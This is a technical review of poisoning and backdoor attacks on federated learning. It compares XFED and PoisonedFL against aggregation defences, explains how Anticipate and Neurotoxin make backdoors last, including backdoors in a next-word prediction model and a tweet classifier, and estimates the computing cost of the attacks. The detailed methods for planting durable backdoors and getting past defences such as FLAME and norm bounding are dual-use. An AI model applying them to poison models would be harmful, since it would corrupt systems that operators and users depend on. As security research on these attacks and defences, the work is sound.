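For each parameter, the client lists the changes between successive global models. It takes their median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the changes from that median. It then calculates

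μ = ‖median + 4 · MAD‖

Suppose a model has one parameter, whose last five changes were 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The median is 0.3 and the MAD is 0.1, so μ is 0.7. In a larger model, the client does this for every parameter and takes the length of the resulting vector. Oddly, the formula keeps the signs of the changes, so if the parameter had fallen by the same amounts, the median would be −0.3 and μ only 0.1.

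The method assumes that, after enough rounds, successive global models become about as far apart as honest clients' models are from each other. But either distance can be much larger than the other. If three clients change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the average moves by 1.0, but the clients differ by at most 0.2. If they change it by −1, 0 and 1, the average doesn't move, but the clients differ by up to 2.

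The second situation is more typical late in training. Suppose the honest clients no longer agree on a common direction, and their updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ in each of d parameters. Two updates are then about σ√(2d) apart. The average of n updates has a length of about σ√(d/n), which is smaller by a factor of √(2n), or 14 with 100 clients. The formula for μ then gives about a fifth of the distance between two typical honest updates, so XFED would be too cautious rather than too bold. The assumption fits Krum better, since Krum changes the global model by one client's whole update.

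In their appendix, Mouri and colleagues make the weaker claim that the change in the global model reflects the scale of movement the server accepts. Their results suggest that a rough scale is enough. On MNIST, the attack worked about equally well for most multipliers between 2 and 10. Against FLAME, its impact was 79 points with a multiplier of 4, 34 with a multiplier of 0, and 2 with a multiplier of 100. The client also doesn't need a long history, since using the last four changes worked about as well as using 36.

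XFED's harmful direction may also explain how clients work together without communicating. The stronger version of the attack reverses the client's "benign model update", which the paper's formulas define as the whole trained model rather than the change made in training. If the formulas are taken literally, the attack pulls every parameter toward zero. All clients start the round from the same global model, so they would independently calculate nearly the same direction, and it would change little between rounds. This would give XFED much of the consistency that PoisonedFL gets by fixing its signs. If the software reverses only the change made in training, each client's direction depends more on its own data.

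XFED needs successive global models, which is a problem in cross-device federations. In one of the cross-device tests, the server selected 1% of 10,000 clients per round for 500 rounds. A client would take part in about five rounds, roughly 100 rounds apart, and under the threat model it can't get the missing models from another device. The cross-device results therefore apply only if clients also receive the global model in rounds they don't join. PoisonedFL doesn't have this problem, because its fake clients share what they receive and at least one of the 240 is almost certain to take part in any given round.

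### Does XFED outperform better-informed attacks?

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The data were iid, and all clients took part in each of the 275 training rounds. The table shows the attack impact in percentage points for four other attacks and the stronger version of XFED. In Min-Max and the attack by Fang and colleagues, the attacker could use the honest updates of all 20 malicious clients. In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker also knew the aggregation rule. SignGuard is a defence that groups updates by their shares of positive and negative values and averages the largest group.

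| | XFED | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.43 | 85.22 | 17.70 | 84.92 | 83.62 |
| Median | 12.21 | 14.31 | 11.43 | 5.15 | 8.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.19 | 21.27 | 13.64 | 5.55 | 14.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 11.91 | 9.08 | 5.58 | 4.69 |
| SignGuard | 81.18 | – | 25.21 | 3.99 | 6.87 |
| FLAME | 79.24 | – | 34.07 | 3.44 | 3.56 |
| FLTrust | 7.35 | – | 8.25 | 4.98 | 7.20 |

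On MNIST, XFED came first against six of the ten aggregation rules and defences tested, and lost under plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. According to the paper's text, however, it beats all the other attacks by substantial margins in almost all cases. Under Multi-Krum, XFED's impact on MNIST was only 1.05 times that of Fang and colleagues' attack, although the range given in the text is 2.29 to 14.135 times that of the other attacks. Under the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack did 40% more damage than XFED, whereas the text describes it as sometimes winning there by a small margin.

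XFED beats other attacks by wide margins against defences that accept or reject whole updates, such as SignGuard and FLAME. Mouri and colleagues argue that most of its updates pass these filters intact, while the median and the trimmed mean remove harmful values one parameter at a time. Against FLAME, Min-Max did less than half as much damage as XFED even though it had access to 20 honest updates, so the attack method mattered more there than the extra information.

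XFED's attackers work independently, which may help against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. On MNIST, XFED's impact against FoolsGold was 36.1 points, compared with 3.4 for PoisonedFL, whose fake clients all send the same update. But with the AlexNet classifier on Fashion-MNIST, XFED's impact was 4.7 points and PoisonedFL's was 4.1.

FLTrust was the only defence that Mouri and colleagues found consistently effective, but it depends on the quality of the server's own data. When the server had a balanced set of 100 examples from the Purchase dataset, the model reached 73.9% accuracy without an attack, and XFED lowered it by 8.8 points. When 90% of the server's examples came from one class, accuracy without an attack fell to 60.2%, and XFED lowered it by 17.1 points.

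### Why PoisonedFL's results differ between papers

PoisonedFL raised the error rate on MNIST against FLAME by 86 percentage points in tests by PoisonedFL's inventors, but by less than 4 points in tests by Mouri and colleagues. The two sets of tests differed in the number of clients, the share selected per round, the data distribution, the type of neural network and the length of training. The tests on Purchase are more closely comparable because both papers used iid data and the same learning rate and batch size. The table shows PoisonedFL's attack impact on Purchase, with the inventors' error rates converted to percentage points.

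| | PoisonedFL's inventors, 10% of 1,440 clients per round | Mouri and colleagues, 1% of 10,000 clients per round | Mouri and colleagues, all 100 clients every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.5 | 62.2 | 43.0 |
| Median | 53.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 41.4 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 45.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| FLAME | 15.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

In the cross-device tests, the two papers report broadly similar results for PoisonedFL under plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum. Under the trimmed mean, PoisonedFL had a larger impact in the XFED paper than in its own, slightly exceeding XFED's 61.0 points. Mouri and colleagues conclude that PoisonedFL is strong in cross-device settings but sensitive to its parameters and poorly suited to cross-silo settings.

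For Multi-Krum, random selection may explain the gap between the two settings. Exactly 20 clients are malicious when all 100 take part, but the number varies when the server draws 100 from 10,000, and it exceeds 20 in about 44% of rounds. If Multi-Krum is always set to expect 20 malicious clients, some malicious updates will get through in those rounds. MPAF's results fit this explanation. Its very large updates should be easy for Multi-Krum to detect, yet its impact on Purchase rose from 3.5 points with all clients taking part to 45.2 with random selection. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that the share of clients selected hardly affects PoisonedFL, but its experiment has no result for Multi-Krum with all clients taking part because the computer ran out of memory.

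The length of training probably matters too. PoisonedFL's effect builds up over many rounds and continues after the model has converged, when honest updates largely cancel one another. Its inventors trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds on the datasets for which they give a number, but they give none for Purchase. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds on MNIST and 500 on Purchase. PoisonedFL needs 50 rounds of history before it can test whether its updates are getting through, which is almost a fifth of a 275-round run but less than 1% of a 6,000-round run. The inventors varied the number of fake clients, the distribution of the data, the amount of local training and the share of clients selected, but not the number of rounds.

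The two papers may have tested different defences under the name FLAME. The PoisonedFL paper describes FLAME as grouping clients by the angle between their complete models. Mouri and colleagues describe it as removing updates that lie too far from the current global model. Complete models from the same round share most of their parameter values, so the angles between them are small, and an angle test could miss a harmful update that a distance test would catch.

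The descriptions of FLTrust are more alike, yet PoisonedFL's impact against it on Purchase was 45.8 points in one paper and under 4 in the other. In the inventors' tests on that dataset, FLTrust gave a malicious update about as much weight as an honest one on average. This could happen late in a long run, when honest updates no longer point clearly in the same direction as the server's own update. Checking this would require running PoisonedFL against the same version of FLTrust for both 500 and several thousand rounds.

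## How does an attack account for what other clients will do next?

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while the model retains it. After the malicious client's last turn, the other clients keep training the model on honest data, and their updates overwrite some of the parameters the backdoor depends on. Researchers track this loss with backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports a next-word prediction test in which an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds without the attacker and reached zero after 24.

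*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents Anticipate, an attack that accounts for how honest clients will respond to the poisoned model in later rounds. The attacker simulates several rounds of future training and chooses the update whose backdoor works best throughout the simulation. Some attackers instead forecast the next global model, but that forecast doesn't show how honest clients will respond.

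### Simulating later rounds

Wen and colleagues consider a server that averages the clients' models with equal weights and applies norm bounding. The attacker controls one client in each round it attacks. It knows that client's data, the global model and the training settings, such as the number of local steps and the learning rate (the size of each step), but it sees no other client's data or update. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the settings because the server chooses them before training starts and sends them to every client, according to Lachnit and Karame (2025) in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*.

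For comparison, Wen and colleagues use an ordinary backdoor attack. The attacker trains the model on triggered examples with the wrong label, usually along with clean examples, then enlarges the update as far as the norm bound allows. This strategy is greedy because the attacker makes the backdoor as strong as possible now and ignores later effects.

In Anticipate, the attacker minimises the error over several rounds. Suppose n clients take part in the current round, and the malicious one sends the model θₘ. The server averages it with the others:

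θ₁ = (θₘ + sum of the other n − 1 models) / n

In the next round, other clients train θ₁ into θ₂, and so on up to θₖ, with no further contribution from the attacker. An ideal attacker would choose the θₘ that minimises

[B(θ₁) + C(θ₁)] + [B(θ₂) + C(θ₂)] + … + [B(θₖ) + C(θₖ)]

where B is the model's error on triggered examples, measured against the attacker's labels, and C is its error on clean examples.

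To solve this problem, the attacker would need to see every update of the current round and have the private data of all the clients in the following k − 1 rounds, whom the server hasn't selected yet. Even with that data, simulating every step of every client would take too much computation.

The version that Wen and colleagues tested uses the attacker's own data as a substitute for other clients' data. The attacker simulates a small group of clients and gives each random batches of the attacker's clean examples. It trains these simulated clients from the current global model, averages the results with θₘ, and simulates the remaining k − 1 rounds. It then differentiates the total error with respect to θₘ, adjusts θₘ to reduce that error, and starts again with new random batches.

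Unrolling means simulating training steps and then differentiating through all of them. Wen and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used it to poison data for centrally trained models. Those attackers didn't know the model's current parameters, and one group compensated by training many models to different stages. In federated learning, the server sends the attacker the exact parameters.

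The simulation can still give a wrong estimate of the attacker's influence. If the attacker simulates nine other clients, the malicious model has a weight of one tenth in the simulated average. If the real round has 1,000 clients, the model's weight is one thousandth, so the attacker would have to correct for the difference.

### Where second derivatives come in

In the first simulated round, the other clients start from the current global model, which doesn't depend on θₘ. If the attacker changes θₘ by a small vector d, θ₁ changes by exactly d/n, provided the update stays within the norm bound. An attacker who looks one round ahead (k = 1) therefore needs only the gradient of the error at θ₁, as in ordinary training.

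From the second round on, the clients start from a model that the attacker has already changed. A client that takes one step with learning rate τ turns θ₁ into

θ₁ − τ∇L(θ₁)

where ∇L is the gradient of the client's own error. If θ₁ shifts by a small vector d, the gradient changes by approximately Hd. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The client's result therefore shifts by

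d − τHd = (I − τH)d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. When the server averages the clients' results, it also averages these effects. With one local step per round, a small change d in θₘ changes θₖ by approximately

(1/n)(I − τHₖ₋₁) ⋯ (I − τH₂)(I − τH₁) d

where Hᵢ is the average Hessian of the clients that train from θᵢ. If each client takes several local steps, the effects of those steps multiply within each client before the server averages them. The product contains a Hessian only if k is 2 or more. The attacker's software never has to write out the whole matrix, since it needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector.

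A one-parameter model with invented numbers shows how much the curvature matters. Suppose ten clients take part in each round, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker shifts its own model by 1, which moves the average by 0.1. If the honest clients' error has a curvature of 5, each later round multiplies the shift in the average by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and only 0.0004 remains after eight rounds. If the curvature is 0.1, each round multiplies the shift by 0.99, and 0.092 remains after eight rounds.

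Suppose the model has both parameters, the steep one and the flat one, and the backdoor responds twice as strongly to the steep one. The norm bound limits the update to a length of 1. A greedy attacker puts most of the update into the steep parameter and gets an immediate effect of 0.22, which falls to 0.04 after eight rounds. An attacker who cares only about the eighth round puts nearly everything into the flat parameter. The immediate effect is then 0.10, and 0.09 remains after eight rounds.

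Shifts in flat directions also add up over repeated attacks. If the attacker sends the same unit shift every five rounds, the total shift grows to about 2 in the flat parameter but never exceeds about 0.10 in the steep one. An attacker who looks ahead can therefore also succeed sooner when its turns are far apart.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) had already derived the same product in *FL-WBC* to explain why some poisoning lasts. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, five of them malicious, and had all five attack together in rounds of ten clients. After each attack, they multiplied the change it had caused in the global model by the Hessians of the clients in the next round. The result was 3.56 after the first attack, whose effect faded quickly. It was at most 0.07 after each of the nine later attacks, and the model kept giving the wrong label until the next attack.

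Sun, Li and colleagues also used this finding to add a penalty to the malicious clients' training. The penalty favours changes in flat directions, which each malicious client estimates from its own data. It reduced the result after the first attack from 3.56 to 1.06 and made the attack more effective. Their attack therefore used second derivatives before Anticipate did, but it measured curvature only in the current round and did not simulate later rounds.

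### Neurotoxin's shortcut

Neurotoxin also makes a backdoor last longer, but it needs no second derivatives. The attacker assumes that honest clients will next change roughly the same parameters that changed in the global model in the previous round. The attacker therefore leaves the parameters that changed most, typically the top 1%, out of its own update. This helps because a small number of parameters accounts for most of the length of an honest update. Zhang, Panda and colleagues describe the method as adding one line of code to an existing attack.

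The Neurotoxin paper tested its attack with norm bounding and one malicious client in each attacked round. In the next-word prediction test, Neurotoxin kept backdoor accuracy above 50% for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for the ordinary attack. With 100 clients per round and 150 malicious updates in total, it lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56. Masking too many parameters made the backdoor less durable, because the attacker had too few useful ones left.

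However, a small gradient doesn't always mean a flat direction. Suppose the steep parameter from the earlier example is already at the value that honest clients prefer. Its gradient is zero, so Neurotoxin treats it as safe to change. Once the attacker shifts it, honest clients halve the shift in every round. In Anticipate, the attacker makes the change first and then simulates the clients' response, so it can detect the problem. In practice, gradients from small batches of data tend to be noisier in steep directions, which may partly correct Neurotoxin's error.

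Zhang, Panda and colleagues calculate second derivatives only to analyse the finished backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin produced a model with a smaller Hessian trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and a smaller maximum curvature than the ordinary attack did. These figures measure the curvature of the backdoor's error, so they indicate how well the backdoor withstands changes to the model. The Hessians in the formula for Anticipate instead describe the honest clients' error, which determines how strongly those clients reverse the attacker's changes.

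Neurotoxin also requires two successive global models, which a single phone rarely receives.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that the original Neurotoxin experiments used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, which can make a backdoor look stronger than it is. It also reports that Neurotoxin depends on whether the malicious clients share their training data. If each client uses its own data, the clients mask different parameters, and their combined changes overlap more with those of honest clients. The attacker could avoid this by giving every malicious client the same dataset in advance.

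Researchers have continued to build on the method. *SDBA* (2024) describes an attack that leaves out every parameter whose gradient exceeds a threshold. *FedSurrogate* (2026) still lists Neurotoxin among the attacks that are hard to detect from the direction or length of an update.

### How well Anticipate works

Wen and colleagues tested Anticipate on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 (100 clients), the attacker wanted the model to label any photograph with a small added pattern as a ship. On Reddit comments (2,000 clients), the attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria is". On Sentiment140, a set of tweets (1,000 clients), the attacker wanted the model to classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The attacker looked nine rounds ahead on CIFAR-10, three on Reddit and two on Sentiment140.

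In the main experiment, the attacker controlled one of ten clients in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500 on CIFAR-10 and Sentiment140, and in 50 on Reddit. Training lasted 2,000 rounds, so 100 of the 20,000 contributions on CIFAR-10 were malicious, or 0.5%. During the first 500 rounds, the share was 2%. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker needs about two clients to be picked about 100 times in those 500 rounds.

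Wen and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment in which the attacker took part in every round for a limited time. The number of rounds given for each dataset differs between the paper's text and its figure caption. The table shows the average backdoor accuracy after the attacker's last round, in per cent, over five runs.

| | Every round: ordinary attack | Every round: Anticipate | Random rounds: ordinary attack | Random rounds: Anticipate |
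|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-iid | 63.70 | 68.04 | 47.55 | 73.75 |
| CIFAR-10, iid | 70.99 | 77.82 | 59.41 | 80.61 |
| Reddit | 11.25 | 27.82 | 10.97 | 31.26 |
| Sentiment140 | 27.93 | 36.92 | 26.88 | 29.93 |

On CIFAR-10, Anticipate's advantage was much larger when the attacker took part in random rounds than when it took part in every round. An attacker with a turn in every round can restore whatever the honest clients remove, so it gains less from planning ahead. In the one random-rounds run that Wen and colleagues plot for non-iid CIFAR-10, Anticipate's backdoor accuracy was about 60 to 65% at the end of training, compared with 20 to 25% for the ordinary attack. The model's accuracy on clean inputs was about the same under both attacks.

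The results on Sentiment140 are weaker evidence of durability. Averaged over all rounds since the attacker's first turn, backdoor accuracy was 50.50% with Anticipate and 37.85% with the ordinary attack. After the attacker's last turn, the gap shrank from about 13 points to 3. Anticipate therefore planted the backdoor faster on this dataset but hardly made it last longer. The attacker looked only two rounds ahead, so its simulation included one round of honest clients responding to the poisoned model. But the gain on Reddit was 20 points with only three rounds, so the number of simulated rounds can't fully explain the weaker result on Sentiment140.

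Wen and colleagues varied how many rounds ahead the attack looks, from three to 11, on non-iid CIFAR-10. Looking further ahead planted the backdoor faster, but looking nine rounds ahead gave the highest accuracy at the end of training, possibly because errors in the simulation build up and make later rounds less realistic. Every setting above three did better than the ordinary attack.

They also compared Anticipate with Neurotoxin when the attacker took part in randomly chosen rounds. The attacker usually lacked the previous global model, so it used its own clean data to estimate which parameters to mask. Neurotoxin lasted longer than the ordinary attack but planted the backdoor slowly and did worse overall than Anticipate. Combining the two slowed Anticipate considerably and produced a similar final accuracy. The comparison is fair for an attacker who takes part only occasionally, but it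 doesn't show how well Neurotoxin would do with the information it was designed to use.

### What the simulation needs

Wen and colleagues tested how much data the attacker needs on non-iid CIFAR-10, where each honest client had 500 images. More data made the backdoor last longer, but 100 images were enough for a strong attack. When the attacker gave the simulated clients random noise instead of images, the simulation no longer predicted the honest clients well enough. A fake client without real data therefore couldn't use Anticipate as described, though the experiments don't show whether artificial images would work.

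The attack also became weaker as the number of clients per round increased from five to 30. With fewer than 20 clients, 100 malicious turns were enough, but with more than 20, the attacker needed more. Averaging divides the malicious change by the number of clients, and looking ahead doesn't prevent this. Cross-device rounds usually include far more clients than any of these tests did.

Greater differences between the clients' data weakened Anticipate too, although it still outperformed the ordinary attack in the most uneven division Wen and colleagues tried. Sun, Li and colleagues, however, found that non-iid data made poisoning harder to remove. They suggest that clients with only a few classes of data train only some of the parameters, which leaves more flat directions in which a backdoor can persist. Both findings can be true if non-iid data creates more flat directions but an attacker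 who looks for them with its own data picks ones that are steep for other clients.

### Defences outside the threat model

Wen and colleagues designed Anticipate to get past norm bounding and say that it doesn't break several other defences. In their tests, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median largely stopped both Anticipate and the ordinary attack. The trimmed mean did not stop Anticipate, but the backdoor faded sooner. They argue that operators may avoid these defences because of the lost accuracy on clean inputs. They report a noticeable drop for all except the trimmed mean, where it was smaller.

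Dao and colleagues' benchmark includes Neurotoxin but not Anticipate, so the best evidence on Anticipate still comes from the original paper. Their tests of an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10 support what Wen and colleagues found for three of the four rules. At the end of the attack period, backdoor accuracy was 5% under Krum, 12% under Multi-Krum and 83% under the trimmed mean. After the attack stopped, backdoor accuracy under the trimmed mean stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

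In the benchmark, the median gave a different result, with a backdoor accuracy of 60%. Dao and colleagues made 10% of the clients malicious, so at least one malicious client took part in about two-thirds of the rounds. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker took part in only a fifth. A rule such as the median may stop an attacker who takes part occasionally but fail when attackers take part often.

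Multi-Krum again lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. On FEMNIST, Dao and colleagues report 74.8% accuracy for plain averaging, 72.5% for Multi-Krum and 54.1% for the median, though their version of Multi-Krum is given the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

Honest clients can also help remove a backdoor that has already got past the server. Sun, Li and colleagues propose a defence in which each honest client estimates which parameters have little curvature and adds random noise to them during training. In their experiments, this removed the attack's effect within one round for iid data and five for non-iid data, and reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. The method targets the same flat directions that an attacker like Anticipate's would look for, but it predates Anticipate and they tested it on simpler attacks.

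### Later attacks and the honest clients' learning rate

In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) also try to account for how the global model will change, but they do so by adapting the trigger. According to Lachnit and Karame, the attacker assumes the worst case, in which the server deliberately trains the model to forget the trigger, and looks for a trigger that would still work. The attacker therefore doesn't have to simulate typical clients. Dao and colleagues found a bug in the released software that let the attack use impossible pixel values, and fixing it weakened the attack significantly. Even so, in their benchmark on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, A3FL's backdoor accuracy was 97%, and it was still above 50% when training ended 300 rounds later.

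Some of A3FL's original success came from the honest clients' settings. Lachnit and Karame noticed that in the original experiments the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply when the attack began. When they kept it constant at 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, the time it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 9.7%. With carefully chosen settings, they shortened the time backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% by 98.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

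The formula for Anticipate helps explain this, because the learning rate τ multiplies every Hessian in the product. In the one-parameter example with a curvature of 5, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 0.0004 of the attacker's shift after eight rounds. A learning rate of 0.01 leaves 0.066, about 170 times as much. The server's learning rate enters the formula in the same way. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server rate lets an attacker plant a backdoor faster but also makes the backdoor fade faster.

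A long-lasting backdoor in a published experiment may therefore be partly due to a low learning rate. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 prominent papers and found that researchers usually chose the honest clients' settings without a systematic method. The attacks they tested didn't include Anticipate. An attacker using Anticipate knows the honest clients' learning rate and can plan for it, but can't change it.

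Other attacks make backdoors more durable without simulating future rounds. In *Chameleon* (2023), the attacker trains the model to represent images containing the trigger much like genuine images of the target class. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the distributed backdoor attack by also training on combinations of the trigger's pieces. On a traffic-sign dataset, its backdoor's success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% higher than the comparison attack's.

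More recent papers report backdoors that last far longer. In *SPA* (2025), backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack on an undefended server, and A3FL's backdoor lasted about as long. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a backdoor that lasted over 1,000 rounds against FLAME, while Neurotoxin's declined gradually. The experiments used different datasets, defences and attack periods, so they don't show whether any of these attacks would outlast Anticipate.

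The accuracy threshold also affects how durable a backdoor appears. Many studies measure how long backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoor accuracy fell quickly while it was above 40%, but lower levels persisted for hundreds of rounds. After one attack in which the malicious clients took part only occasionally, backdoor accuracy had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. A 50% threshold would class that backdoor as gone long before then, even though it still worked on roughly one in five triggered inputs.

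## What do second-order computations cost the attacker?

In Anticipate, the attacker chooses its update by predicting how honest clients will respond to it in later rounds, which requires second derivatives. Writing out the full Hessian is infeasible for all but very small models, but multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few times as long as computing an ordinary gradient. Anticipate needs a lot of computing resources mainly because the attacker has to simulate many clients over several rounds, keep the simulation in memory, and repeat it every time it adjusts the update.

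### The full Hessian and the Hessian-vector product

ResNet18, the image classifier that Wen and colleagues attack on CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters. Its Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The matrix is symmetric, so the attacker would need to store only half of it, but would need a new one for every training step it simulates.

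Fortunately for the attacker, every Hessian in the formula for Anticipate multiplies a vector, and the result is another vector of 11 million numbers, which takes up only 44 megabytes. Software can calculate it without the matrix, using the identity

Hv = ∇(vᵀ∇f)

Here f is the model's error and v is a fixed vector. To get vᵀ∇f, the software multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in v and adds the results. This gives a single number, which the software can differentiate the same way it differentiates the error.

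For f = x²y and v = (1, 2), the gradient is (2xy, x²), so vᵀ∇f = 2xy + 2x². Differentiating this gives (2y + 4x, 2x), which equals (10, 2) at x = 1, y = 3. The longer method is to compute the full Hessian, whose rows at that point are (6, 2) and (2, 0), and multiply it by v, which also gives (10, 2).

The time needed to compute a Hessian-vector product grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, differentiates a single number in a small multiple of the time it takes to calculate that number, however many parameters there are. Calculating the number vᵀ∇f takes one gradient and one multiplication per parameter, and differentiating it to get the product takes a small multiple of that time. Doubling the number of parameters therefore about doubles the work for a product, while a full Hessian needs four times the space.

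Measurements roughly agree with this. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, an article for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed these products for an image classifier similar to ResNet18 and two transformers, ViT for images and BERT for text. They conclude that a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. With JAX, which compiled the calculation first, a product took two to three times as long for all three models. With PyTorch, which they could not get to compile the calculation, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, slightly above their stated range. Wen and colleagues also used PyTorch.

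*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares the Hessian-vector product with the full Hessian, though for an attack on centralised training. The attacker alters the training images to increase the curvature of the error around each one, so that the finished model passes its tests but fails when its inputs contain a little noise. On one graphics card, calculating the full Hessian for CIFAR-10 images took about 8 seconds, and a Hessian-vector product took about 0.008 seconds.

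These derivatives are with respect to the 3,072 colour values of an image, not the model's parameters, so the matrix has only 9.4 million entries. The gap would be far wider for 11 million parameters. Software can build a full Hessian by computing one Hessian-vector product per column, and at 0.008 seconds per product, 11 million columns would take about 24 hours.

The product also contains less information than the Hessian, because it shows the Hessian's size in only one direction. He and colleagues wanted to make the whole Hessian large, but they report that the attack remained effective with only the product.

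### How much work a simulation takes

The attacker in Anticipate needs to know how a change in its own model θₘ would affect the total error over k simulated rounds. It first runs the simulation forwards to get the models θ₁ to θₖ, then works backwards. It takes the gradient of the error at θₖ and multiplies it by I − τHₖ₋₁, where τ is the honest clients' learning rate and Hₖ₋₁ is the Hessian at θₖ₋₁. It adds the gradient of the error at θₖ₋₁, multiplies the sum by I − τHₖ₋₂, and so on back to θ₁. Each multiplication acts on a single vector, so each simulated local step requires one Hessian-vector product.

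The attacker repeats this for every adjustment of θₘ, so the total work is proportional to

adjustments × rounds × simulated clients × local steps

Wen and colleagues looked nine rounds ahead on CIFAR-10. Suppose the attacker simulates ten clients per round and makes 100 adjustments. The first simulated round needs no second derivatives, so each step takes one gradient computation. Each step in the other eight rounds also needs a product. The table is based on the assumption that a gradient and a product together take as much computation as two to four gradients. It leaves out the smaller amount of computation needed to measure the error in each round.

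| | One local step per client | Eight local steps per client |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps per adjustment | 90 | 720 |
| Steps that need a product | 80 | 640 |
| Cost per adjustment, in gradients | 170–330 | 1,360–2,640 |
| Cost of 100 adjustments, in gradients | 17,000–33,000 | 136,000–264,000 |

An honest client that makes one pass over 500 images in batches of 64 computes eight gradients. Even with one local step per simulated client, the attacker does about 2,000 to 4,000 times as much work. Only a factor of two to four comes from the second derivatives, and the rest comes from the size of the simulation and the number of times the attacker repeats it.

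With extra processors, the attacker can simulate the ten clients of a round at the same time, but each round can start only after the previous one ends, and so can each adjustment. With 100 adjustments, the attacker still has to simulate 900 rounds one after another and work back through them.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is much slower than an ordinary backdoor attack. They expect the usual delays in federated learning to hide the extra time, and suggest that the attacker use hardware several times faster than the slowest device the server allows. By the count above, that hardware would still be too slow if honest training already took up most of the round. Making ten adjustments instead of 100 would still take 200 to 400 times as much work as one pass of honest training.

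### How much memory it takes

Working backwards through a simulation requires the values from every step, so the software keeps each simulated client's parameters and the network's layer outputs for each step until it has finished with that step. The amount stored grows with the number of rounds, clients and local steps, but not with the number of adjustments, because each adjustment starts afresh.

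Wen and colleagues report that five rounds with ten simulated clients and batches of 64 images fit into 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. If each client takes one local step, the simulation contains 50 copies of the model's parameters, which take up 2.2 gigabytes. Layer outputs probably take up most of the rest. The CIFAR-10 attack looked nine rounds ahead, which would take about 20 gigabytes if memory grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

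An attacker can run out of memory before running out of time. If the processor is slow, the attacker can make fewer adjustments and accept a weaker result. An attacker who runs out of memory has to shorten the simulation, include fewer clients, use smaller batches or recompute values instead of storing them.

### Cheaper versions of Anticipate

Wen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the computation. In one, the attacker measures the error only in the last simulated round. The resulting backdoor was the most durable of all at the end of training, because the attacker aimed at the most distant round, but it took much longer to plant than with the full version. Measuring only the last round also saves little computation, since the attacker still has to simulate all nine rounds and work back through them.

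In another version, the attacker picks a random number of rounds, up to nine, for each adjustment and measures the error in all of them. If every number is equally likely, the average simulation has five rounds. Four of those need second derivatives, compared with eight in the full version, which halves most of the work. The attacker still needs as much memory, since some simulations will have nine rounds.

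The third version combines the two by running a random number of rounds and measuring the error only in the last. Wen and colleagues recommend it because it saves time, and report that it still worked better than the ordinary attack. All three versions were still much slower than the ordinary attack.

All of these versions use second derivatives. An attacker could avoid them by simulating the later rounds, computing the gradient of the error at each resulting model, and adding up the gradients as if every change to θₘ carried over unchanged to the later models. The attacker would then need no Hessian-vector products and could discard each round immediately after using it.

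But this would remove the information that makes looking ahead worthwhile. In the earlier example with a steep and a flat parameter, the attacker would assume that its shift survived equally well in both, so it would put most of its update into the steep one, as the greedy attacker did. The simulation could still show the attacker that the backdoor fades, but not which parameters would preserve it.

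### Differentiating through training to poison data

To improve a poisoned example, a data poisoner has to work out how changing it would change the trained model. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation contains another one, the training of the model.

If training runs until the error stops falling, this effect has an exact formula, but it contains the inverse of the Hessian. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, compare the formula's computing requirements with those of several alternatives. The last row of the table comes from Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. In the table, d is the number of parameters, T is the number of simulated training steps, p is the total number of values in the poisoned examples, and κ is the ratio of the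 largest curvature to the smallest. The memory column excludes the examples themselves.

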